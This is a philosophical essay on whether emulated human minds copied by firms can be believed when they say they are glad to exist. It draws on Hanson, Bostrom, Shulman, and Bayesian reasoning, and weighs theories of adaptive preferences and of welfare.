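Hanson also saw limits to this selection. People who copy themselves wildly because they like the company of their copies become numerous for a while, but then lose out to lineages that invest better. Wages matter per unit of output rather than per hour, so a fast worker can undercut one who merely tolerates poverty. In the long run, Hanson expected the winners to give up only the comforts that don't raise productivity enough to cover their cost.

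Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that the fittest way of life might be non-stop drudgery, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure if that let them make more. Preventing new people of this kind from arising would achieve nothing, because the existing ones would multiply until they dominated.

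Suppose 10,000 people become emulations, and only one of them accepts subsistence terms. The other 9,999 are not copied, while her line doubles 20 times and reaches 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 members. About 99 per cent of the population then accepts subsistence terms, although nobody has changed her mind. Her line is still less than a tenth of the population after ten doublings, but it is a majority after 14. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less, and at one doubling a day the whole process would take 20 days.

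The same process can favour minds that accept being deleted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save one member's state at her most productive moment, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks under an hour. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets a group outbid others for computers, so emulations who object to deletion could no longer afford to run.

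Shulman also expects these groups to check their members' loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. Such tests could establish that a copy who says she is glad to exist means it, but we can still learn very little from a sincere answer.

### What near-unanimous approval is worth

Bostrom gives an example of this effect. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arose, it died out before anyone evolved who could wonder about it. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the other planets and look back on a long history of success. They would see this history whether such success was common or extremely rare, so the history would be no evidence that success was common. Similarly, if only people who approve of nearly any life leave many copies, a survey of the copies will find approval whether their lives are good or bad.

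How much a copy's endorsement should change our minds depends on how much more often people endorse good lives than bad ones. Let g be the probability, before we ask, that a life is good. Let a be the rate at which people with good lives endorse them, and b the rate at which people with bad lives do. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a life is good, given that the person endorses it, is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

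As an invented example, suppose that 95 per cent of unselected people with good lives endorse them, as do 50 per cent of those with bad lives. If we start with even odds, one person's endorsement raises the probability that her life is good to about 66 per cent. If selection for willingness raises the two rates to 99.9 and 99 per cent, her endorsement raises that probability to only about 50.2 per cent.

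If half the lives in each group are good, surveys of 1,000 people from each would find about 725 endorsements in the unselected group and about 995 in the selected one. The second survey is nearly worthless as evidence, although a defender of copying could easily present it as much better news.

Asking a million copies would help only if we knew how often copies withhold endorsement when their lives are good and how often they do when their lives are bad. With these figures, we should expect about 1,000 refusals if all their lives were good and about 10,000 if all were bad. But to interpret 10,000 refusals, we would need to know how often copies with this temperament refuse to endorse a bad life, and we could learn that only from copies whose lives we already knew to be bad.

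Refusals to endorse remain informative after selection. People with bad lives are ten times as likely to refuse as people with good ones, both in the unselected group (50 per cent against 5) and in the selected group (1 per cent against 0.1). If good and bad lives were equally likely beforehand, a single refusal in either group raises the probability that the life is bad to about 91 per cent. An employer that resets unhappy copies to an earlier state therefore erases almost the only useful answers it will get.

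In the 1994 article, Hanson says the most copied emulations might each become poorer, but that this would not be bad from their point of view. Their choice would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, as parents prefer children to leisure. The choice would show their preference, but he also explains why almost everyone remaining to choose would share it, so how common it is gives no independent evidence that their lives are good.

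### Thriving and putting up with it

These figures assume that selection changes only how readily people endorse their lives. It could also change how good the lives are. If we know that the firm copies people who love the work, rather than people who would approve of anything, we might start out 80 per cent confident that a copy's life is good. Her endorsement would then raise this to 80.1 per cent. Our fairly high confidence would be justified almost entirely by what we already knew about her and the job.

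Some of the traits that competition favours would improve a life. For example, Hanson expects emulations to be calm about ending, and an hour-old spur who isn't afraid has a better last few minutes than one who is.

But selection could also favour people who want to live and are miserable. Another participant in an online discussion remembered reading that mice can be made to want painful brain stimulation, and could easily imagine people wanting painful lives in the same way. An unhappy person who loves life would be an excellent candidate for copying, because she would accept the terms, work hard to pay for her hardware and never choose to end her life.

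Competition would remove such a person only if her unhappiness made her less productive. *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's own review of the economics of slavery, offers some evidence on this. He finds it plausible that American plantation slaves produced more when their owners threatened them with pain, even though their lives were worse for it. He notes that people can suffer pain they strongly dislike and still live long, productive lives and raise children. If the same is true of emulations, a clan's success is weak evidence that its members are happy.

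### Would buyers choose docile workers?

Caplan thinks employers would copy people who are willing to put up with a lot. In his 2016 Econlib review, he points out that Hanson predicts emulations' behavior from how people usually behave, while also saying that only a tiny, hand-picked group will be copied. Caplan asks why this group wouldn't be the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint.

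Hanson replies that people's willingness to submit at work has always varied. Workers in rich countries today accept being openly ranked and ordered about far more than most foragers or farmers would have, and we still understand those earlier people by analogy with ourselves. He argues that the analogy should also work for emulations, even if they are "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than we are. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast. But if selection raised the endorsement rates only to 98 per cent for good lives and 80 per cent for bad ones, an endorsement would raise the probability that a life is good from 50 per cent to 55 instead of 66. A fairly small change in temperament, which left emulations much like us, would therefore remove about two thirds of the endorsement's effect.

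Caplan and Hanson tried to settle the matter by checking Hanson's book. Caplan said at least 90 per cent of its details would be wrong if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and afterwards Caplan lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counts 12 disagreements among 19 usable verdicts, or 63 per cent, and attributes six of them to Caplan's belief that emulations would have no personality in the human sense. He asks Caplan to name any workers who are both highly productive and robot-like. While writing the book, Hanson had used dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity at work and found nothing that favoured robot-like people.

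Caplan had already objected on Econlib that this research studies people who are free to quit. Studying them may reveal little about people who can't. He adds that slave owners had to guess what each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill nine slaves in ten. Employers of copies would know much better what to demand, because the copies would come from only a few originals.

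A commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that employers would know so much. If emulations run fast and a human owner checks on them once a day, three or four years pass for them between checks, as long as the longest sailing voyages of earlier centuries. That would make threats less effective and lead an employer to value someone who works faithfully when nobody is watching, and that person may well be docile.

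Caplan, who expects most emulations to be slaves, also expects them to have "little human personality", because their owners would breed them for docility like farm animals. He calls this a great outcome, but only because he doesn't think emulations would be conscious. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on scaring them into obedience. Owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this, and copying someone who is already docile would be quicker.

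In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports finding very little support for this in research on slavery and personality, and no data on docility itself. Buyers in the American South paid more for men, for artisans, and for slaves guaranteed not to be ill or run away. The premium for this guarantee looks like a payment for something close to docility, although whether someone runs away also depends on their chances of escape and whom they would leave behind.

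The psychology gives Hanson more support. Researchers who describe personality by five broad traits treat docility as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and lower openness to new ideas. Neurotic people tend to be less productive, and of these traits only agreeableness looks like an advantage in most jobs. An employer who hired a thousand docile people would probably get many anxious ones, but a copying firm needs only one original, and some docile people are calm and brilliant.

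Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who reviewed the book, expected worse. He thought firms would drug and alter emulations until they thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits are more useful than they look. Breaks make even highly motivated people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who get on with their colleagues often do better than those who only do their tasks. Love and sex can help people form those relationships. Hanson adds that the emulation economy would want to copy people like Alexander largely unchanged, because he has a demanding job and still writes long, careful essays in his spare time.

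These habits matter less in the short tasks Shulman describes, because each copy starts rested and exists for only an hour, so it has little use for friends at work.

Hanson's argument about personality seems stronger than Caplan's. Hanson gives good reasons to think the most productive workers would be recognisably human, and Caplan cites no research to the contrary. But a warm, inventive, sociable workaholic who never asks for more would meet every standard of productivity Hanson mentions, and her approval of her life would still be almost no evidence that it was good.

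### If most people would say yes

A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* argued that if a large fraction of people would approve copies at low wages, an employer would hardly need to select for willingness. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people in the example above accepted the terms, and their lines all grew at the same rate, each line's share of the population would only double, whereas the single willing person's share in the original example grew almost 10,000-fold. A population descended from 5,000 people would have much of the variety of human temperament, including people who complain a lot.

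Willingness may be fairly common. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a person's successor, not a second copy that is already running, so the answers show only that many people have a broad view of survival. He adds that someone with a narrower view might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects.

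Hanson's 1994 statement that few productive people would work at subsistence levels counts against this reply. But he later described emulations as comfortable and never hungry or ill, which makes the offer more attractive, so perhaps more people would accept it than he first thought.

It also matters which people accept. The invented figure of 50 per cent for how often people with bad lives endorse them could describe two populations. Everyone with a bad life might have an even chance of endorsing it, depending on their mood that day. Or half of all people might endorse any life, while the other half never endorse a bad one. If the 5,000 who accept the firm's terms are the ones who would endorse any life, this very mild selection raises the rate from 50 per cent to 100, and their approval is no evidence that their lives are good. If they accept for some unrelated reason, such as curiosity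 about the future, the rate doesn't change. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but people who are willing to take on a hard life are probably also more likely to approve of it afterwards.

Selection would also continue after there were enough willing workers. Among the 5,000 lines, those willing to accept slightly worse terms could undercut the others, and those willing to accept even worse terms could undercut them in turn. The reply is therefore most convincing where a law sets minimum terms that most people would accept, because nobody could then leave more copies by agreeing to less. Bostrom similarly proposes taxes and subsidies that would keep people who still enjoy life competitive. He thinks only a worldwide authority could make this last, since places without such policies would outcompete those that had them.

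### Our own love of life

Selection also shaped human beings. Ancestors who saw no point in going on presumably left fewer children, so most of us might approve of our lives even if they were bad. Pallies accepts this but defends our approval as a reasonable attitude, not as evidence of welfare. If selection makes the copies' approval poor evidence, it could make ours poor evidence too. If evolution has raised the rate at which people endorse bad lives to 90 per cent, and people endorse good lives 95 per cent of the time, then a person's endorsement raises the probability that their life is good from 50 per cent to only about 51. Nobody knows the true rates, because measuring them would require a way to recognise bad lives without asking the people living them.

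Hanson's supporters could take this as a reason to trust the copies. We are also products of selection, and most of us are confident that our lives are worth living, so perhaps selection weakens endorsement as evidence less than the figures suggest. This would be a good reply if the selection that produced us were like selecting copies for willingness.

Selection can work much faster on copies than on humans. Bostrom observes that people who wanted as many offspring as possible today would donate to sperm or egg banks whenever they could, and that hardly anyone does, because human desires are poorly adapted to the modern world. The fastest-growing human group Hanson mentions is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child stayed in the group and did the same, the Hutterites would multiply by 4.5 each generation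 and take about nine generations, or more than 200 years, to grow as much as an emulation's line could in 20 days. Their children would also differ from them, whereas a copy starts with all its original's values. Still, a slow process can eventually go as far as a fast one, and evolution has had many thousands of generations to work on us.

The stronger reason for distinguishing the two cases is that discontent was useful to our ancestors. It made them look for food, rest when they were exhausted, and get away from those who treated them badly. Someone who felt content while hungry and cold would have been in danger of dying, so human approval of life had to depend partly on how life was going. An emulation doesn't have to find food, and if discontent leads it to hold out for better terms, it leaves fewer copies. Competition could therefore weaken the connection that makes human approval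 informative. Some choosiness would remain, because a clan that accepts unprofitable offers will go bankrupt, but a clan can choose offers by profit without considering how the work feels.

A firm that needs its copies' approval has a motive to select for it, whereas nobody selected our ancestors for their approval. If a regulator required 99 per cent approval, the firm could improve the work or find an original who is easier to please, and finding a different original would often be cheaper.

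A regulator that wanted more informative answers could pick ordinary lawyers at random, run an emulation of each in the job for a year, and ask the emulations what they think of their lives. But it could use only lawyers who agreed to take part, so unless it offered enough that nearly everyone said yes, the sample would again be selected for willingness.

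## Whether a clan's contentment is an adaptive preference

People who have few options often come to want only what they can get. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it in a way that may make it a bad guide to how well the person is doing or what she should get. A critic of copying might say that a clan's happiness with twelve-hour days at subsistence wages is adaptive in this sense. This objection differs from the one about selection for willingness, because selection biases a survey by changing who answers it, while adaptation would be a flaw in each copy's own attitude.

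Whether the criticism is fair depends partly on how the original came to like the work. Suppose the firm copies three contract lawyers. The first, an heiress, has never needed money. She has tried idleness, travel and two other careers, and prefers drafting contracts all day to any of them. The second, a debtor, wanted to play the cello, but after fifteen years of loan repayments and long hours she no longer misses it and says concerts bore her. The third grew up as a pupil at a boarding school that trained children for legal work, where teachers praised long hours and seldom mentioned any other kind of life. Each lawyer agrees to be copied a thousand times. All 3,000 copies do the same job for the same pay and say, in much the same words, that they are glad to exist.

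### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares them too sour, and stops wanting them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would have to say that the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can't easily justify keeping them from him. La Fontaine, whose version of the fable Elster quotes, asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

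Elster faults the fox's preference for how it came about. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton explains that the fox has a drive that works "behind his back" to bring his desires into line with the world. A Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want only what is available may end up equally content, but he changes his desires deliberately. Elster calls this character planning and does not count the result as an adaptive preference.

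On Elster's account, the heiress's contentment is not adaptive, because every option was open to her. The debtor's is adaptive if she stopped wanting the cello without noticing why, and her remark about concerts sounds much like the fox's. It is not adaptive if she decided to give up music to stop being miserable about it. The pupil is harder to classify because she never wanted another life, so she had no disappointment for an unnoticed drive to relieve. Nothing therefore seems wrong with her preference on this account, although many people would trust it least of the three.

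### Widows, widowers and a list of capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen uses a health survey to show that contentment can be a poor measure of how well people are doing. In India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of widowers. But the widows were more often malnourished, as Jessica Begon recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). Sen thinks the women had learned to expect less. A government relying on the survey answers would have sent its doctors to the men. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen as saying that someone ill-fed and unsheltered can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

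Sen doesn't need to know how any particular widow formed her opinion, so his warning applies to all three clans. An inspector who followed him would find out what the copies can do instead of asking whether they are content. Emulations need not go hungry or fall ill, but the inspector could check whether a copy can take a week off, save money, or keep a friend who doesn't work for the firm.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. She replies to Elster that people often adjust to reality without noticing and are better for it, as when a child who meant to be the best opera singer in the world grows up to want something else. But in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are "bad bases for social policy". She lists central capabilities, which are opportunities that a flourishing human life requires, such as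 health, emotional attachments and the use of practical reason. She gives weight to a habitual preference for having these capabilities but not to an equally habitual preference for going without them.

Capability theorists don't object when people leave an opportunity unused, such as a celibate monk who sees the value of what he gives up. When the heiress drafted contracts all day, she too could have stopped whenever she liked. Her copies work the same hours but can't afford to stop, so the life they approve of isn't quite the one she loved. If free time belongs on Nussbaum's list, she should discount their approval of a life without it, as she would discount the approval of the debtor's and the pupil's copies.

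Begon thinks this approach risks being circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to draw up the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it.

### What the debtor would want with money

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development, combines the two approaches. In the definition Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in good ones. Khader limits the definition to basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree about that more readily.

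The heiress formed her taste for the work in excellent conditions, so Khader's definition does not cover it, regardless of how the work affects her copies. The debtor's acceptance is probably adaptive if the copies' lives fall short of basic flourishing, but it is not adaptive if the copies are comfortable enough to meet that modest standard. The pupil's school was a poor place to form any preferences, but it is hard to say what she would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere.

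With ordinary people, we usually have to guess whether Khader's last condition is met. Copying would make it easier to check, at least for the debtor. Suppose the firm pays her a large fee for the use of her mind. She starts with exactly the same preferences as her copies, but she is no longer poor. If five years later she says she would never take such a job again, the copies' acceptance probably depended on the poverty. If instead she asks the firm for work because she is bored, it probably didn't. The test is imperfect because a habit that took fifteen years to form can outlast its cause. It also wouldn't help with the pupil, because a fee can't change her childhood.

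### Changing minds and changing who exists

Adaptation changes a person's preferences to fit her options, whereas selection changes who exists without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose a man owns a thousand foxes and doesn't want to share his grapes with them. He could hang the grapes out of reach and wait for the foxes to talk themselves out of wanting them, or he could find the one fox that has never liked grapes and copy it until its copies outnumber the others. Either way, a survey will show that most foxes don't care for grapes. But the copied foxes haven't deceived themselves, and their answers are true.

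The heiress's copies are like those foxes. Someone who judges preferences by their history has no reason to distrust the copies' preferences, but someone who judges by content may still object to what the copies approve of.

Their clean history resolves only part of Elster's worry. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if the wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". An owner who says that none of his foxes wants grapes is relying on a fact he produced by withholding the grapes, whether that discouraged his foxes from wanting them or selected foxes that never did. A firm that defends its wages by pointing to its contented workers is in the same position if it found those workers by offering those wages. Holton notes in his preface that if preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so they would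 give a utilitarian no guidance. A firm that can search widely enough for an original gets much the same result without anyone's preferences adapting.

The two processes can also combine. The debtor adapted before she was copied, and her thousand copies inherited her resignation though they never had to repay her loans. The heiress's copies will also change over time. On the first morning a copy may badly miss the garden and the free afternoons. If after ten years she says that she still misses them but loves the work more, she doesn't seem to have fooled herself. If she says she never cared for gardens, someone should check that against the heiress's old letters. Anyone who suspects a clan of adapting can compare what the copies say with what the original said before the copying, whereas Sen had no such record for the widows.

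### Defenders of adapting, and a sceptic

Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers reject as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He sorts the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The debtor could pass this test. Suppose she thinks hard about those fifteen years, admits that she gave up the cello because she had no time for it, and finds that she now prefers a well-drafted contract. It would be odd to insist that she really wants the cello. The pupil could pass too, although the standards she would use in reflecting came from the same school as the preference.

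In *Precis of The Minority Body*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. When disabled people say they value being disabled, others often treat this as an adaptive preference. Barnes calls that a testimonial injustice, meaning that it wrongs people by refusing to believe them. She points out that everyone's body limits them. Men can't give birth, for example, but nobody treats a man's contentment with being a man as a way of coping.

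According to Begon, Barnes trusts preferences that come from facts about who a person is and distrusts those that come from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's wish to stay with her husband. By that standard, we should trust the heiress's clan but be wary of the pupil's, and of the debtor's if her poverty was unjust. Barnes's warning would also apply to people who can't imagine enjoying life as software and dismiss a copy who says she is glad to be an emulation by replying that she has merely got used to having no body.

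But a copy can like being an emulation without liking the terms of her job. Begon says that many deaf people think their deafness enriches their lives and want no compensation for it, but that few would say the same of the exclusion and stigma that come with it. Similarly, a copy's pleasure in her virtual surroundings is no evidence that a twelve-hour workday is reasonable.

Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), argues that some moral consideration other than adaptation explains what is wrong in the troubling cases. Suppose a copy of the heiress and a copy of the debtor have equally tiring days and enjoy them equally. If the hours are too long, they are surely too long for both, even though only one of them once wanted to be a cellist. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) defends the older view against Dorsey, arguing that adapting can change the reasons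 behind a preference and so make it irrational. The debtor may be an example, if she says she avoids concerts because they are dull but the real reason was the ticket price.

Dorsey seems right about the hours. The history matters more when an inspector can't tell directly how good the copies' lives are and has to rely on what they say. The inspector then has more reason to believe the heiress's copies than the debtor's, because the heiress had tried the alternatives and had nothing to gain by persuading herself that she didn't want them.

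Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. The pupil's love of contracts may be bad for the child who arrived at the school and good for the adult who has built her life around it. If her copies are new people, none of them was ever that child, so they share only the adult's standpoint. The school may then have harmed the pupil without harming any of the thousand copies who work for the firm.

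Applied to the three clans, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Heiress's clan | Debtor's clan | Pupil's clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Not adaptive | Adaptive, unless she changed on purpose | Probably not adaptive |
| Sen | Contentment is a poor measure | Same | Same |
| Nussbaum | Discount it if the copies lack a central capability | Same | Same |
| Khader | Not adaptive | Adaptive if the copies lack basic flourishing | Unclear |
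| Bruckner | Rational if endorsed on reflection | Same | Same |
| Barnes | Trust it | Be wary if the poverty was unjust | Be wary |
| Dorsey | Judge the lives and terms directly | Same | Same |

### Telling contented people that they are owed more

If the inspector told the heiress's copies that their contentment doesn't count, a copy could fairly answer that she is a competent adult who remembers being rich and knows her own life better than he does. Capability theorists have faced similar complaints for discounting what women in poor countries say they want. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, calls pervasive mistrust of already underrepresented groups a serious injustice in itself, and copies might well lack power despite their numbers.

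In Robeyns's summary, Khader warns of three mistakes outsiders make. They may treat a lack of options as a psychological problem, and so offer the debtor's copies counselling when they need money. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a copy accepts long hours because her wages keep a retired copy running. They may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar setting, and life among people who share one's memories would be very unfamiliar.

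Evidence on how common adaptation is among humans is mixed. Robeyns cites David Clark, who found only limited support for it in research on poor countries. She also cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed British people born in 1970. Among the sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. If copies are like humans in this respect, some of the debtor's copies might never use a right to leave, even if the firm made leaving easy.

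Begon answers the charge of paternalism by separating two ways in which a preference can mislead. It may be a bad guide to the person's own interests, like a kidnap victim's affection for the kidnapper. Or it may be a bad guide to what she is entitled to, even if she understands her interests well. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be reasoning soundly, because she cares more about them than about herself or expects them to look after her later. It would be insulting to call her confused, but her choice is no reason to give her health, or any other widow's, lower priority.

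The inspector can take the same position on the copies. He can believe that they are glad to exist and still deny that this settles what the firm owes them. He doesn't have to make them rest, either. Capability theorists generally want people to have opportunities without being forced to use them, so a copy with a right to a free day could still spend it drafting contracts.

This answer works better for the debtor's clan than for the heiress's. Begon treats a preference as an unreliable guide to justice if the person formed it without having had the central capabilities. This applies to a woman in a patriarchal society who never had the comforts she says she doesn't want, but not to someone who enters a religious order with other options open to him. The heiress had every option, so if she thinks that nobody needs free days, Begon's test gives no reason to exclude her opinion from discussions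 of what belongs on the list of central capabilities. Her copies remember the same free days, so a thousand people now hold that opinion, and the firm could easily make it a million. The test was designed for people whose numbers don't depend on their opinions. It might be fairer to count the heiress and her new copies once, since the copies begin with no experience of free time that she didn't have.

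The firm might reply that if competition has driven wages down to subsistence everywhere, perhaps no copy can reasonably expect a day off. Begon accepts that the central capabilities depend on what people can reasonably expect, so a person in the sixteenth century had no claim to the health care that the widows were owed in 1944. But nobody in the sixteenth century could have provided modern medicine, whereas the heiress still has free afternoons, and her copies remember having them.

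Khader recommends that an outsider who suspects adaptation first find out from the people concerned how the preference affects their basic flourishing and then, if the suspicion holds up, work out with them what to change. This may be harder in a clan than in a village, where one neighbour has usually lived elsewhere and come back with different ideas. The debtor's copies all began with the same opinions on the same morning. The debtor herself is the person most likely to start an argument among them, because she has since lived differently for five years, with money and a cello.

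## Whether endorsing one's life tracks how well it goes

Suppose the firm copies a lawyer without choosing her for her willingness, and she has never had to talk herself out of wanting anything. One of her copies works twelve hours a day, has four waking hours to herself, and says she is glad to exist. Even if nothing has distorted her answer, it doesn't follow that her life is going well for her, because that depends on what welfare is, which philosophers disagree about.

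### What her gladness would have to measure

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Feeling glad is pleasant, so it adds a little to the copy's welfare, but otherwise it is only a sign of how pleasant her life is. Her welfare depends mostly on how her work feels, since she works twelve of her sixteen waking hours. Suppose an hour that feels neither good nor bad is worth 0, and each of her four free hours is worth 2. Her free time is then worth 8 a day, which makes up for the work only if the work averages no worse than −2/3 an hour. If it averages −1, perhaps a mild but constant weariness, her day totals −4. She could live like this for years and still look forward to every evening and be sincerely glad to exist.

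She might also be so absorbed in drafting that she feels neither pleasure nor weariness. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a view with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism that counts such absorption as happiness, because nothing in it is bothersome. People who hold this view value happiness only as freedom from suffering, so they would find nothing wrong with the copy's life but would deny that the firm did her any good by starting it.

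If welfare is getting what one wants, endorsement is part of welfare, because a copy who wants to exist is getting something she wants. How much it counts depends on how we weigh desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its users wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If we just add up satisfied desires, this addiction would improve your life. Parfit thought we should instead count desires about one's life as a whole. A firm could do something similar to its copies by making them long to empty an inbox, which they always manage to do. On Parfit's preferred version, the emptied inboxes count for little and the copy's wish to have this life counts for a lot. But she may also wish she could raise a child, and that unmet desire still counts against her welfare even if she is glad to exist.

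Endorsement comes closest to being welfare if a life goes well to the extent that the person is satisfied with it. Even then, someone can be glad to exist but dissatisfied with her life, so the firm would have to ask about both. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), adds that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous, meaning that it must not depend on ignorance of something that would change the person's mind, and that her standards must not come from indoctrination or manipulation. A copy whom the firm has reset after a bad month fails this test if hearing about the month would change her answer. Copies of someone whose school trained her to love long hours probably fail it too. But a copy who learns that the firm chose her original for approving of almost anything, and doesn't mind, seems to pass. She is informed and nobody manipulated her original, so Sumner's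 conditions don't exclude satisfaction that comes from a very easily satisfied temperament.

Other philosophers think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for us whatever we think of them. On this objective list view, a copy can endorse her life completely while it goes badly, because she has no friends and learns nothing new. Ronald Dworkin held that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it, which would make endorsement necessary. It still wouldn't be sufficient, since endorsing her life doesn't give the copy friends. Surveys of well-being mostly leave such goods out. Replication Index, a blog about psychological research, points out that the psychologist Ed Diener rejected the Aristotelian approach in an influential 1984 article because it depends on a particular set of values.

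### A million answers and no zero

Pallies cites a compilation of surveys, *Do Humans Suffer a Psychological Low in Midlife?* (Blanchflower and Oswald 2017), as evidence that people approve of their lives. It combines seven data sets, in which 1.3 million randomly sampled people answered questions about happiness or life satisfaction, to find out how the answers vary with age. Five of the data sets show a low in midlife, and all seven do after adjustment for factors such as marriage and employment. This gives some support to a defender of copying, because the answers would not dip at around fifty if people approved equally of whatever life they had.

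A huge sample doesn't correct for people who never answer. Blanchflower and Oswald find it plausible that unhappy people decline surveys, and mention a Canadian study that lost half its participants over time. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, puts the worldwide average answer for 2023 to 2025 at 5.4 on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Pollsters tend to miss people who are homeless, displaced or gravely ill, so the true average is probably lower.

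Whether the worldwide average of 5.4 indicates a good life depends on where on the ladder life stops being good, and people disagree widely about that. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, respondents on average put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. The worldwide average is far above the first figure but barely above the second.

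Dupret and Plant give the example of saving someone who will live another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. This is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2. For a copy with a less satisfying life, moving the neutral point can turn a benefit into a harm. If she reports 4 for 30 years, her life is worth +60 points with the neutral point at 2 and −30 with it at 5.

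More surveys may not settle this. Dupret and Plant think people may be entitled to set their own neutral point if welfare is satisfaction with one's life. A hedonist should put that point where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, whatever she says about wanting to live. Health economists have a similar difficulty. They usually score being dead as 0, so states worse than death need negative scores. According to *Drop Dead* (2020), they have not agreed how low those scores should go.

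It is also doubtful that a good hour cancels an equally intense bad one. Contestabile reports experiments by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who asked people to imagine a world containing only extremely happy and extremely unhappy people. On average, participants thought it better for that world to exist only if at least about 76 per cent of its people were happy, and they gave similar answers about happiness and suffering within one life. For mild feelings, they weighted suffering about one and a half times as heavily as happiness. If the participants are right, the copy's four good hours make up for her work only if the work averages no worse than about −0.44 an hour.

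### The same life hour by hour

People who rate their lives highly don't necessarily enjoy their days. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers from Americans and found that life ratings kept rising with income, but daily mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Kahneman and two colleagues later revised this, concluding that mood keeps improving with income for most people and levels off only among the unhappiest. *Happy Lives* (Lewis 2025) reprints the abstract of a newer study by Coniglio, Hoxhaj and Patimo, which used records of how Americans spend their time and concluded that richer people divide their time differently but that "money does not buy happier time". If that also held at subsistence, a hedonist would worry less about how much the copies are paid than about how they spend their time.

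In a study that the philosopher William MacAskill describes in *What We Owe the Future*, psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random moments and asked whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it would still get done. People chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking time. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) retells the then-unpublished study and calculates that an American adult would skip 23 years. The blogger also infers that people consider the skipped time worse than nothing. This inference is hasty, because someone may skip a pleasant train journey just because she is impatient to arrive, without considering that she will have fewer hours to live.

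Even so, the result suggests that people can endorse their lives even if they would happily skip much of them. The copy works for 75 per cent of her waking time, so she might want to skip much more than 40 per cent. A spur spends its whole life on its task, so one that would rather jump to the end of its hour is choosing, perhaps without noticing, to have no experiences at all.

Asking whether people would repeat an experience can mislead too. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged it by how it ended. The firm decides when to ask a copy whether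 she would do another year, and if she says she gladly would, she may similarly be thinking of a good last week.

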